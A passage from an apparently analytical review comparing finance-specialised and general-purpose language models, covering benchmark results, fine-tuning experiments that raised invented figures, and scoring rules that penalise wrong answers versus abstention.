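| Calculate a financial measure | 89.2 | 76.0 | 48.4 | 25.3 | 100 |
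| Put events in order of time or cause | 62.0 | 50.6 | 42.0 | 45.8 | 91.7 |
| Answer "what if" questions | 83.9 | 72.2 | 47.2 | 22.0 | 100 |
| Estimate users' sentiment | 18.8 | 16.4 | 13.4 | 6.7 | 57.9 |
| Rank companies from their reports | 54.1 | 22.5 | 40.5 | 46.0 | 96.0 |
| Predict a closing share price to within 1% | 32.1 | 36.9 | 5.1 | 9.9 | 32.3 |
| Average | 61.5 | 53.3 | 41.3 | 35.7 | 84.8 |

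GPT-5 ranked first, just ahead of Gemini 3 at 61.3%. Both now have successors. Qwen3-235B was the best open-weight general model. Dianjin-R1-32B was the best finance model, ahead of FinX1 (27.9%), Fino1 (21.8%) and Fin-R1 (11.5%), but it scored 5.6 points below Qwen3-32B, a general model of the same size.

Almost all of that gap comes from two tasks, calculation and "what if" questions. Dianjin-R1 scored slightly higher than Qwen3-32B on four of the other seven, including judging whether stated figures are accurate, the task closest to fact-checking. Dianjin-R1 seems weaker than Qwen3-32B at reasoning but about equal in factual knowledge of finance. Two of the tasks, estimating sentiment and predicting prices, don't measure factual accuracy. Without them, the averages are 50.5% for Qwen3-32B and 43.6% for Dianjin-R1.

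Guo, Zhang and colleagues blame the finance models' training data, which they say relies too heavily on public datasets and is too narrow, with some of it limited to customer-service questions. They didn't test this explanation. The finance models' age is at least as likely a cause. The smaller Dianjin-R1 is built on Qwen2.5, and if the larger one is too, Qwen3-32B is a generation newer and has had more training in reasoning.

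Fin-R1 can be compared more directly with a general-purpose model, because its base, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was given the same test. The base scored 21.0%, nearly twice Fin-R1's score. Bias against Fin-R1 is unlikely to explain the result, since three people who worked on BizFinBench.v2 also helped to build Fin-R1. But the size of the gap depends on the prompt. On the task of judging stated figures, Fin-R1 scored 0.5% and its base 33.8%. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, Fin-R1 scored 35.7% and its base 31.9%. Fin-R1's 0.5% was therefore probably due to answers in the wrong format. The base still scored higher overall with the step-by-step prompt, at 19.6% against 14.2%.

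General-purpose models were just as sensitive to the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 39.5% with the plain prompt and 13.7% with the step-by-step one. That difference is almost five times the gap between Dianjin-R1 and Qwen3-32B, so changing the prompt could reorder the ranking on these questions.

BizFinBench.v2 measures accuracy without separating invented facts from other mistakes, so a bank worried mainly about made-up figures would learn little about them from the average score. Six experts read 500 wrong answers from each selected model to identify the faults. For GPT-5 and Gemini 3, the most common was failing to combine information from several sources.

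The models ranked very differently on the tenth task, managing a simulated portfolio. DeepSeek-R1 made 47%, while GPT-5 lost 14% and finished last of the six general-purpose models that took part.

### When most models score alike

FinQA, ConvFinQA and TAT-QA are the standard public tests of question answering on financial reports, and developers of finance models often quote them. The tests no longer separate models well. Stanishevskii and colleagues report combined scores on the three tests that range only from 79.7% to 90.7% across the 31 models.

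The same researchers, at Lime FinTech, compiled 3,993 other questions. Some imitate professional exams, such as the three levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) qualification for investment professionals. Others cover trading and derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. Scores on the exam-style questions range from 46.6% to 87.8%.

| Model | Kind | Public tests | Exam-style | Trading |
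|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | general-purpose | 90.7 | 87.6 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | general-purpose | 87.3 | 76.3 | 72.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | general-purpose | 85.7 | 73.8 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | general-purpose | 85.1 | 68.9 | 67.4 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 (24B) | general-purpose | 85.6 | 57.5 | 58.9 |
| Fin-o1-8B | finance | 85.4 | 57.8 | 55.0 |
| Fin-R1 (7B) | finance | 85.7 | 56.5 | 52.1 |
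| Fino1-8B | finance | 79.7 | 46.6 | 43.7 |

Fin-R1 ties with DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger general-purpose model, on the public tests but scores 17 points lower on the exam-style questions. A buyer who saw only the public scores could reasonably choose the smaller, cheaper model and discover the gap only after starting to use it.

When scores are close, the order of the models may be due to chance. On a test with 1,000 questions, a score near 80% has a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way. Fin-R1 scored 77.4% on FinQA and Qwen3.5-397B scored 77.7%, so a test of that size can't show which is more accurate, even though Qwen3.5-397B has more than 50 times as many parameters.

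Wrong reference answers also begin to matter when models score near the top of the scale. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) cites error rates of 5% and 6.5% in the reference answers of two widely used general benchmarks. If 5% of a test's reference answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 95%. Another model could score higher only by repeating some of the mistakes, for example because it had seen the answer key in training, which happens as public test questions end up in developers' training data over time. Both problems can decide the ranking when the best models all score 90%, but they have little effect when the best models score 40%.

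A test like FinQA can still identify a weak model, and Fino1-8B clearly scores lowest. But it can't show which of the better models a bank should trust with harder tasks.

Stanishevskii and colleagues didn't fully document where the exam-style questions came from, so some may also be in training data. GPT-5.2 judged all the answers, including its own. The newer GPT-5.4 scored 73.8%, compared with 86.0% for GPT-5.2, an odd result that may come from the settings. The questions also mostly test knowledge and reasoning, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a model will rely only on the filing it is given.

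The finance models' drop from one kind of test to the other isn't clear evidence against financial training either. Mistral Small, a general-purpose model, dropped by about as much as Fin-R1. Stanishevskii and colleagues' main results don't include the base model Fin-R1 was trained from, so that model might have dropped just as far.

### Missing figures and long statements

Accuracy on answerable questions doesn't measure how often a model invents a figure, the error that worries banks most. *FINTRUST* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by taking 1,000 questions about financial text and tables and deleting the numbers needed to answer them, so the correct response was always "None". A separate set of 800 questions, with nothing deleted, tested calculation from documents. The first column of results below adds together all invented answers, whether the model said it was certain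 or uncertain.

| Model | Kind | Invented an answer (%) | Calculated correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | general-purpose | 18.4 | 47.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | general-purpose | 18.9 | 61.2 |
| o4-mini | general-purpose | 21.5 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | general-purpose | 21.5 | 55.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | general-purpose | 22.7 | 57.8 |
| Dianjin-R1-7B | finance | 25.3 | 39.2 |
| Fin-R1 (7B) | finance | 28.7 | 32.4 |
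| FinX1 (70B) | finance | 31.2 | 58.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | general-purpose | 31.6 | 63.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | general-purpose | 36.9 | 63.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | general-purpose | 38.5 | 59.0 |

Five general-purpose models invented answers less often than any of the three finance models, and three did so more often. Dianjin-R1-7B, a small finance model, invented answers less often than GPT-4.1. The two small finance models were the least accurate at calculation, which Hu and colleagues attribute to their size. FinX1, the larger finance model, was about as accurate at it as the general-purpose models.

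A model's skill at calculation was a poor guide to how often it invented answers. GPT-4.1 mini was second best at calculating but second worst for inventing answers, while Qwen3-235B invented the fewest answers but was among the weakest at calculating. In RealFin, finance models also compared better with general ones when information was missing than when it was complete, a difference that a single average accuracy score would hide.

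The models' stated confidence gave users little warning of invented answers. Fin-R1 expressed certainty in almost every answer it invented. FinX1 expressed uncertainty most often, but still in only about a fifth of its invented answers.

Most of these tests use short extracts, whereas an analyst works from complete statements covering several periods. In *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built the FinIndices test from the full balance sheets, income statements and cash-flow statements of 829 listed companies. The average question comes with about 16,000 tokens of text, compared with about 1,000 in FinQA.

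The reports' length makes it easy to pick the wrong column, and many answers have to be calculated because they aren't printed anywhere. For example, to find a company's revenue for the twelve months to June 2025, a model has to add the figures for the first half of 2025 and all of 2024, then subtract the figure for the first half of 2024. Some questions include reports for periods that aren't needed. Others leave out a necessary report, in which case the model should reply that the information is insufficient.

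Half of the test conditions supply the formula for the measure in question. The models answer with either one value or a table, and a table counts as correct only if every value in it is right.

| Model | Kind | One value, formula given | One value, no formula | Table, formula given | Table, no formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | general-purpose | 79.6 | 64.9 | 70.7 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | general-purpose | 62.4 | 48.2 | 26.5 | 12.5 |
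| Dianjin-R1-32B | finance | 41.3 | 32.4 | 11.4 | 5.3 |
| Fin-o1-14B | finance | 28.2 | 18.3 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Fin-R1 (7B) | finance | 10.9 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Financial training should help most when a model has to supply the formula itself. On single values, Dianjin-R1-32B kept 78% of its score when the formula was not given, the general-purpose Qwen3.5-35B kept 77%, and Fin-R1 kept less than half. These results show no sign that the finance models were better at supplying formulas than a general-purpose model of similar size.

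These scores come from 640 questions that experts had checked and corrected. When given the formula, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about half as much or less on tables from the unchecked part of the data, so many of the reference answers there may be wrong. The research team includes members of Alibaba's Qwen group, which makes several of the ranked models, so there is reason for some caution about Qwen's position, though Google's Gemini scored higher than every Qwen model on single values.

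### Errors in calling financial tools

Models increasingly get their figures by calling a tool, which means writing a command for other software to run, as in Kang and Liu's share-price test. A wrong command can fetch the wrong company's data or start the wrong transaction. In *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild*, Noël (2026) counted invented command names, wrong values and badly formed commands in 1,000 finance cases and 1,000 general ones.

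Llama 3.1 8B made such errors in 61.3% of the finance cases and 21.7% of the general ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Qwen 2.5 0.5B, a model one-sixteenth the size, made them at similar rates, 17.4% in finance cases and 20.0% in general ones, and that small difference could easily be due to chance.

The smaller model didn't have the same trouble with finance commands, so their difficulty alone probably doesn't explain Llama's errors. Noël suggests that Llama may have struggled with specialised terms or with the more complicated format of the commands, but didn't test either idea. Both models are general-purpose, so the results don't show whether financial training would have closed Llama's gap. They do show that a model's error rate on general tasks can badly understate its error rate in finance, so a bank should test the exact model it plans to use on its own tools.

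### Why a bank might still choose a finance model

These rankings can't isolate the effect of specialisation, but a bank can use them to see which available model does better on a given set of questions. On current evidence, the more accurate model is usually a large general-purpose one, though accuracy isn't the only consideration.

Finance models tend to be small enough for a bank to run itself. Hu and colleagues ran Fin-R1 and Dianjin-R1-7B on four graphics processors and the 70-billion-parameter FinX1 on two newer ones, but used outside companies' services for all the general-purpose models. A bank that runs its own model can keep client records and unpublished results on its own machines. It also avoids per-question fees and the risk that a supplier will change or withdraw the model. For simple, frequent questions where staff check the answers, these advantages may outweigh a lower score.

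However, small general-purpose models with downloadable weights have the same privacy and cost advantages, so these aren't reasons to choose a financial model over a general one. Qwen3-8B needs about as much hardware as Fin-R1 and scored 12 points higher on the exam-style questions in FINESSE-Bench. BloombergGPT doesn't offer other firms the privacy advantage because, as *FinGPT* points out, neither the model nor its data is public.

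Specialised training is easier to justify for a narrow job that a firm repeats thousands of times. *FinGPT* gives the example of BloombergGPT turning ordinary requests into Bloomberg's own query language, which is useful mainly to Bloomberg's customers. Tong and colleagues measured the effect of narrow training by fine-tuning the general-purpose Qwen3.5-35B on 6,301 worked solutions that Gemini had written for questions like those in their test.

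Without formulas, the model's accuracy on single values rose from 47.9% to 56.5%. On tables it rose from 15.3% to 19.1%, only six more correct tables out of 157. Scores on five other financial tests rose by 0.6 to 2.4 points, so the training did not visibly harm the model's wider financial knowledge. The trained model still scored about eight points lower on single values than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no special training for the task.

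## Experiments that compare one model before and after financial training

Tong and colleagues ran a matched comparison, testing Qwen3.5-35B before and after training. Other researchers have used this design to test classification, summarisation, error-finding, share-price prediction and, in Sun and colleagues' case, answering questions about sustainability reports. Specialised training often helped with tasks that resembled the training examples, but it made invented figures far more common in the experiment that counted them most directly.

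### Early gains in sorting text

In *Using Pre-trained Language Model for Accurate ESG Prediction* (2024), Xia, Yang and Liu presented two specialised versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They fine-tuned one, ESGLlama, on sentences sorted into ESG categories such as climate change and business ethics. For the other, FinLlama, they continued Llama 2's pretraining on about 5.3 million sentences from ESG and financial texts, then fine-tuned it on about 86,000 examples that included sentiment analysis and financial questions.

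FinLlama was 8 to 46 percentage points more accurate than Llama 2 on three of four sentiment tests, and about 2 points less accurate on the fourth. In classifying headlines, FinLlama's accuracy was 87.8%, compared with 43.1% for Llama 2, but the gap in F1 was smaller, at 69.8 compared with 61.8. FinLlama and the other new model also classified ESG sentences more accurately than Llama 2 in most of the settings tested.

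Part of the gain probably came from practice with the type of question. FinLlama's fine-tuning examples and the sentiment and headline tests all included material from the FinGPT project. General-purpose models also contributed to its ESG skills, because Qwen, GLM and GPT-3.5 labelled the ESG training sentences before people reviewed them.

Xia and colleagues didn't test whether either model answered factual questions correctly. The models sorted sentences, a task in which they couldn't make up figures.

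### Li and Liu's experiment

Li and Liu asked their models to write summaries. They had made two specialised versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a general-purpose model that its developer had already trained to follow instructions.

- The *language-trained* version learned from about 1,000 examples of summarising financial text, picking out key points and listing risks.
- The *fully trained* version learned from the same kind of examples plus about 500 questions and answers on financial concepts and 2,000 calculations, such as ratios and growth rates.

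Li and Liu trained each version with QLoRA, a low-memory method that leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. They ran each version through its examples once, on a single graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory. They used the same base model and training settings every time, so the versions differed only in the kind and number of examples.

Each version then summarised the same 240 short texts, 160 synthetic and 80 from real 10-K filings. Half of the texts contained absolute amounts, such as revenue in dollars. The other half contained none, though some had percentages. A faithful summary of these texts would also contain no absolute amounts.

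Li and Liu sorted invented content into three levels by how hard it is to detect. A simple search for currency symbols and codes finds the overt kind. A program can find large numbers without a currency only by comparing the summary with the source. The hardest kind implies something about an amount without giving a number, so a checker has to understand the sentence. The table gives the percentage of summaries that the automatic detector flagged at each level.

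| Level | Example | Original | Language-trained | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt: amount with a currency | "USD 1.3 billion" | 5.4 | 82.5 | 90.8 |
| Covert, explicit: large number without a currency | "1011 million" | 3.3 | 34.6 | 45.8 |
| Covert, implicit: claim about an amount, without a number | "revenue increased" | 17.9 | 3.8 | 13.3 |

One of the real excerpts, from the chipmaker Nvidia, reported that data-centre revenue had risen 142% but gave no dollar amounts. The original model repeated the 142% and added no figures. The language-trained version reported company revenue of $1.3 billion, growth of 13%, operating cash flow of $1,038 million and a fall in operating income. The fully trained version also gave revenue of $1.3 billion, but with growth of 11% and operating cash flow of $1,011 million. It added that data-centre revenue had risen 14% to $1.1 billion. None of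 the trained versions' additions were in the excerpt, and their growth rates were far below the real 142%.

The language-trained version improved at other tasks. In a small test with ten examples of each task, its score rose from 3.8 to 4.9 out of 5 for extracting key points and from 3.6 to 4.4 for listing risks, but fell from 4.7 to 1.6 for summaries. A bank that tested only the first two tasks would have missed this decline.

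### How well the result holds up

The detector made mistakes, particularly with real filings that contained amounts. It flagged 14 of the original model's 40 summaries of such filings, but Li and Liu found that the model had copied the amounts correctly. Texts with no amounts give the cleanest comparison, because copied amounts can't cause false alarms there. The table shows the percentage of summaries flagged for an amount with a currency.

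| Texts | Number | Original | Language-trained | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, no amounts | 80 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Real filings, no amounts | 40 | 2.5 | 90.0 | 70.0 |
| Synthetic, with amounts | 80 | 0.0 | 58.8 | 95.0 |
| Real filings, with amounts | 40 | 35.0 | 90.0 | 85.0 |

Across all 120 texts without amounts, the detector flagged 0.8% of the original model's summaries, 96.7% of the language-trained version's and 90.0% of the fully trained version's. The gap between the original and the trained versions is too large to be due to chance. Two people checked a sample of the summaries. Among the 142 on which they agreed about overt inventions, the detector missed one invention and wrongly flagged seven summaries, six of them from the original model. The trained versions' high rates therefore mostly reflect real inventions rather than detector errors.

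The evidence that arithmetic training made matters worse is much weaker. Li and Liu base that conclusion on the rise from 82.5% to 90.8%, but the whole rise comes from synthetic texts with amounts. On the 80 real excerpts, the rate fell from 90.0% to 77.5% in the fully trained version.

Li and Liu's control for the amount of training doesn't settle the question either. The fully trained version was trained on 3,500 examples and the language-trained version on only 1,000, so they trained another version on 3,500 language examples. Its rate was 64.6%. There was a 26-point gap between this version and the fully trained one, which they attribute to the added types of data.

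However, in all 27 of the control model's summaries of synthetic texts that Li and Liu inspected, the model repeated one sentence pattern until it ran out of space, which left little room for invented figures. They accept that this made the 64.6% too low. The 26-point gap must be affected too, because they calculated it from that figure, although they maintain that it isn't. They also added the questions and the calculations at the same time, so the experiment can't show which of the two had an effect.

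Li and Liu's claim that training increased invention at all three levels depends almost entirely on amounts with a currency. For texts that contained amounts, the detector flagged the same number of the trained versions' summaries for numbers without a currency as for currency amounts, because it counted "USD 3.3 billion" both as a currency amount and as "3.3 billion". For texts without amounts, it flagged no numbers without a currency, although the human checkers found some.

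For implied claims, the detector flagged inventions at the highest rate in the original model. Li and Liu attribute this to the detector mistaking faithful paraphrases for inventions, and say the original's true rate was near zero. They may be right, but the detector also missed nearly half of the implied claims that both checkers had identified. The checkers often disagreed with each other too, with a kappa of 0.45. The three levels are useful for describing errors, but the scores for the hardest level are too unreliable to rank the models.

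Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent, though not enough to change the main finding. The abstract gives the fully trained version's overt rate as 98%, but the tables give 90.8%, which matches the count of 218 flagged summaries out of 240. The original model's reported rate of 5.4% is slightly too low, since the counts for each type of text add up to 15 summaries, or 6.3%.

That finding comes from one 7-billion-parameter model, small sets of synthetic training examples and a single task, summarising. Larger models might invent fewer figures or, as Li and Liu point out, invent figures that are more plausible and harder to catch. The three released finance models in Hu and colleagues' test invented answers to between 25% and 31% of questions with missing numbers, so rates of 90% are probably not typical. The experiment shows that a small amount of careless financial training can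 make a model much more likely to invent figures, but it doesn't show that all financial training has this effect.

### Better arithmetic, less restraint

To test whether poor arithmetic explains wrong figures, Li and Liu trained a further version of the model on calculations alone. They gave it and the original model 50 financial calculations and told both to reply with only the final number. The original got none within 1% of the correct answer, while the calculation-trained version got 16 within 1% and 3 exactly right.

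The original model lacked numerical skill, but it almost never added an amount to a summary that shouldn't have one. Every calculation example ends in a number, so a model can learn to calculate from such examples without learning when to leave numbers out.

However, Li and Liu didn't show both changes in the same model. They report no summary results for the calculation-trained version and no calculation scores for the fully trained one. Their results show that training can improve arithmetic and can remove restraint, but not that better arithmetic causes the loss of restraint. The language-trained version had lost its restraint without any calculation examples.

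### Finding errors and predicting share prices

Other matched comparisons show that the same financial training can help with one task and harm another. In He and colleagues' test, models had to find 4,123 planted errors in 973 financial documents, and got credit only if they picked out the right sentence and named the type of error. Dianjin-R1-7B scored higher overall than its base model but far below Qwen3-8B. The F1 scores below show where it improved on its base model.

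| Kind of error | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (base) | Dianjin-R1-7B (finance) | Fin-R1 (finance) | Qwen3-8B (newer, general) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, such as an impossible date | 14.67 | 18.72 | 5.63 | 47.60 |
| Financial knowledge, such as a misused term | 8.33 | 17.19 | 1.63 | 38.60 |
| Reasoning, such as text that contradicts a table | 3.79 | 8.66 | 0.95 | 27.96 |

Dianjin-R1-7B's largest gain was on errors that require financial knowledge, where specialised training should help most. The share of its error reports that were correct rose from 13% to 36%. The share of errors it found rose from 6% to 11%, so it still missed almost nine in ten.

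Fin-R1, which has the same base model, got worse at detecting every kind of error. Answers in the wrong format may explain part of the fall, as they probably did for its low score in BizFinBench.v2. He et al. conclude that financial training on related tasks, such as question answering, doesn't improve error detection, but Dianjin-R1-7B's gain is a counterexample.

Training on the task had a clearer effect. He and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model, on planted errors, and its overall F1 rose from 43.15 to 53.85, compared with 63.63 for human readers. The gains were especially large for ambiguous wording, from 2 to 26, and for conflicting statements, from 29 to 51. Scores on five other financial tests rose or fell by no more than about two points. But the same automatic process produced both the training and test errors, so some of the improvement may come from learning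 what those artificial errors look like.

The test also suggests that further training on non-financial material can damage a model. A version of Qwen3-8B that DeepSeek had trained further on general reasoning scored 23.31, compared with 39.99 for the original. He et al. suspect that the extra training damaged some of the model's existing abilities.

Results for share prices are just as mixed. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* tested 13 models using information about 45,964 quarterly reports filed between 2001 and 2024. The models gave each company a score for its predicted share price reaction, relative to the market. The study compared the resulting company rankings with actual returns on the first day the market could react and on the next trading day.

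Finance models as a group did slightly better on the first day whenever the input included the report's text. They led by 0.006 to 0.013 in rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect ranking. There was no reliable difference on the next day. General-purpose Qwen models had the highest individual scores on both days.

Results against base models varied by finance model. Fin-R1 beat its base model with four of the five sets of input on both days, although it had been much worse than that model at finding errors. Fin-o1-8B and ODA-Fin-RL-8B both beat their base model, Qwen3-8B, with all five sets on the first day but trailed it with four of the five on the next.

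All of these correlations were below 0.08, so even the best models predicted returns only weakly. The correlations also don't measure factual accuracy, since a model can misread the revenue figure and still correctly predict that the share price will rise.

### Learned templates

Researchers have proposed several ways in which fine-tuning can make errors more common. Li and Liu suggest that their models learned a template for financial summaries. By their account, the models shortened the text they were given before fine-tuning. Afterwards, they produced the usual contents of a financial summary (revenue, growth and cash flow) and filled any gaps with generic amounts.

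The repeated amounts are good evidence for this. "USD 1011 million" appeared in half of the fully trained version's summaries and in none of the language-trained version's. The language-trained version's most common repeated amount was "USD 3.3 billion", which appeared in 37% of its summaries but only 2% of the fully trained version's. Neither amount appeared in the original model's summaries.

Other phrases are weaker evidence. The phrase "operating cash flow of USD" appeared in 97% of the language-trained version's summaries, but it can introduce a correct figure. All 80 of that version's summaries of synthetic texts with amounts contained at least one listed phrase, but the detector found an invented amount in only 47.

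The change was also quick. Li and Liu's software adjusted the weights once for every 16 examples, so one pass through 1,000 examples took about 63 adjustments. That is very little training for a model to learn finance, but it could be enough to pick up a standard form of summary. Li and Liu haven't traced the stock amounts to particular training examples, which would directly test whether the models had memorised them.

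A bank can check a model for this fault before using it. Li and Liu suggest having the model summarise many unrelated texts and counting the figures that recur. They treat any figure that appears in more than 10% of the summaries, whatever the texts contain, as a sign of a learned template.

### Training on unfamiliar facts

Fine-tuning can also damage what a model already knows. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this with closed-book questions about facts such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question many times, with different worked examples in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of the same size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested each resulting model on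 separate questions.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. As it learned them, its accuracy on the test questions fell. A simple equation accounted for 86% of the variation in accuracy:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

Here K is the share of the training set made up of known examples the model has learned, and U is the same share for unknown examples. Learning an unknown fact therefore did about as much harm as learning a known one did good.

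The damage came mostly from long training. Gekhman and colleagues trained a model only on facts it didn't know. When they stopped training at the point where accuracy peaked on a separate set of questions, the model still correctly answered 95.6% of the questions it had reliably known. After 50 passes through the examples, it correctly answered only 55.8%. Removing the unknown facts from the training set also prevented most of the damage. But training only on the facts the model knew best didn't give the highest accuracy, because the model also needed practice with facts it recalled only some of the time.

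In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that the mix of facts within each category matters too. They invented people with four attributes, including a university and a year of birth, and taught a small Qwen model about some of them. They then fine-tuned it on questions in which every fact about one attribute was new. Its accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for people it had already been taught about, and it also got worse at unrelated questions based on Wikidata, a public database of facts.

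Even a few new facts did severe damage if the training set contained no familiar facts of the same kind. This could be the case in financial training that introduces a new reporting measure only through unfamiliar figures. Dang and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model paid less attention to the person's name in the question. Training on a few familiar facts near the end largely repaired the damage.

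Fine-tuning does not always make a model less accurate on facts it could already recall. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained a small Qwen model on 8,000 facts it could already recall and 8,000 it could not. Its accuracy on other facts it had recalled well before training peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points. Training it only on facts it could already recall caused no such fall.

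They then reduced the loss to about 2 points with a method called self-distillation. Training normally minimises the model's error on the examples, the task loss. Self-distillation adds a penalty:

total loss = task loss + λ × distillation loss

The distillation loss grows as the model's word probabilities move away from those of a copy saved early in training, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. With the penalty, the model learned the new facts almost as well as without it but forgot far fewer old ones.

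Kaplan and colleagues also tested why the forgetting happens. Fine-tuning might teach a general habit of answering, whether or not the model knows the answer, or new facts might interfere with similar ones already stored. To compare these theories, they taught the model the countries of 10,000 invented places, some with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others with random codes. Training on the realistic names reduced accuracy on real places by 10.3 points, while training on the codes reduced it by only 2.1. With a million invented places, the losses were 39 points for names and at most 4 for codes.

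If a habit of answering had caused the damage, the damage should have been similar in both cases, so the result favours interference. In Kaplan and colleagues' mathematical account, learning a new fact disturbs an old one in proportion to how much the model's internal representations of the two names overlap. This may be a particular risk in finance, where many companies have similar names, but the experiment used places rather than companies.

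But interference is a poor explanation for Li and Liu's results. Their models went through the examples only once, whereas Gekhman and colleagues found that most of the damage came late in training. Li and Liu also trained only weights added to the attention layers, which relate the words of a text to one another. When Kaplan and colleagues restricted training to those layers, their model learned about 1% of the new facts and forgot very few old ones. Li and Liu's models also failed by adding figures to a text they were given, rather than by forgetting facts. Interference could better explain losses on closed-book questions, such as FinMA-7B's lower score than its base model on financial acronyms, though nobody has shown that it caused them.

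### Examples that always give an answer

Training examples usually pair a question with a full answer. If the answer includes facts the model hasn't already learned, training on it teaches the model to produce claims that its earlier training doesn't support. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing the examples would help. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with no previous instruction training, on 3,468 general conversations.

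The main method breaks each example answer into separate claims. A second model writes five questions about each factual claim, and the base model answers each question twice. The claim stays if answers to at least two of the questions support it and answers to no more than two contradict it. The second model then rewrites the example without the failed claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains. About a fifth of the factual claims failed this test.

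Becker and colleagues asked the resulting models for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia. They also tested a simpler filter from earlier research, which removes claims that the base model assigns a low probability.

| Training examples | Refusals, out of 500 | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| Without low-probability claims | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
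| Without claims the base model couldn't recall | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

The main method cut unsupported claims from about 9,000 to about 2,000, but the model refused half of the requests and gave only half as many supported facts. The simpler filter removed nearly a third of the unsupported claims while barely increasing refusals or reducing correct information. Some unsupported claims can therefore be removed without teaching the model to refuse, but a larger reduction requires many more refusals.

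Either interference or a habit of guessing could explain these results. Leaving unfamiliar claims out of the examples removes new facts that could disturb old ones, and it also stops training the model to state things it hasn't learned. The conversations weren't about finance, so the effect could be larger or smaller with financial training.

For summaries, Li and Liu suggest training on pairs of examples, one where the source gives an amount and the summary repeats it, and one where the source gives no amount and the summary leaves it out. They have not yet tested whether this would restore the original model's tendency to leave out amounts that the source doesn't give.

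## Tests of whether models decline questions they cannot answer

Becker and colleagues' filtered training made a model state far fewer false claims, but it also refused half of the requests. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. A test that counts only correct answers gives a wrong answer and a refusal the same score.

### What a wrong answer should cost

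A scoring rule can put a number on the difference. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −λ, where λ is a penalty that the tester chooses. If a model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ) = p − λ(1 − p)

Abstaining scores 0, so answering pays only when p − λ(1 − p) is above 0. Rearranging gives p(1 + λ) > λ, or

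p > λ / (1 + λ)

With no penalty, the threshold is 0, so a model should always guess. With λ = 1, it should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. The threshold rises to 80% at λ = 4 and 90% at λ = 9.

In this invented example, two models answer the same 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
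| A | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80% | 60 | 0 |
| B | 66 | 4 | 30 | 66% | 62 | 50 |

Model A has clearly higher accuracy than Model B. At λ = 4, however, A's 20 errors cancel out its 80 correct answers, while B scores 50 points. The ranking changes at λ = 0.875. If B is the same as A except that it abstains when unsure, then A correctly answered 14 of the 30 questions that B declined, or 47%. Answering them raises the score only when the threshold is below 47%, which means a λ below 0.875.

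GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 tied on accuracy in Patronus AI's test on company filings, but Llama 2 gave far more wrong answers. Under the same rule, with a penalty of λ = 4, GPT-4-Turbo scores −51 and Llama 2 scores −387. Neither was worth using at that penalty, since a program that refused every question would have scored 0.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary accuracy scoring is a main reason why models still guess. They prove that when a test gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, abstaining is never the best choice, however unsure the model is. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but "I don't know" may still score below an answer with invented content under its marking guide. Developers choose training methods and models by these scores,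 so a model that guesses when unsure can beat an otherwise identical one that abstains. Most of the finance rankings also report plain accuracy, which gives developers the same incentive.

Guessing begins earlier, in pretraining. Kalai and colleagues show that a pretrained model will make false statements even if its training text contains none, because some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern from which the model could work them out. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. A small company's capital expenditure is similar, since it can't be worked out from other companies' spending. Search helps by supplying the filing, but when the search finds nothing, a guess can still raise the score on a test that measures only accuracy.

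OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research, points out that models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that it is clear how confident a model must be to answer.

A 2026 follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested how the scoring method affects whether a simple safeguard appears worthwhile. Four general-purpose models answered 4,326 closed-book general-knowledge questions. With the safeguard, each model answered twice, compared its two answers and abstained if they disagreed. The table gives percentages of all questions. The shares of wrong answers are differences between two published scores, so they may be off by a percentage point.

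| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
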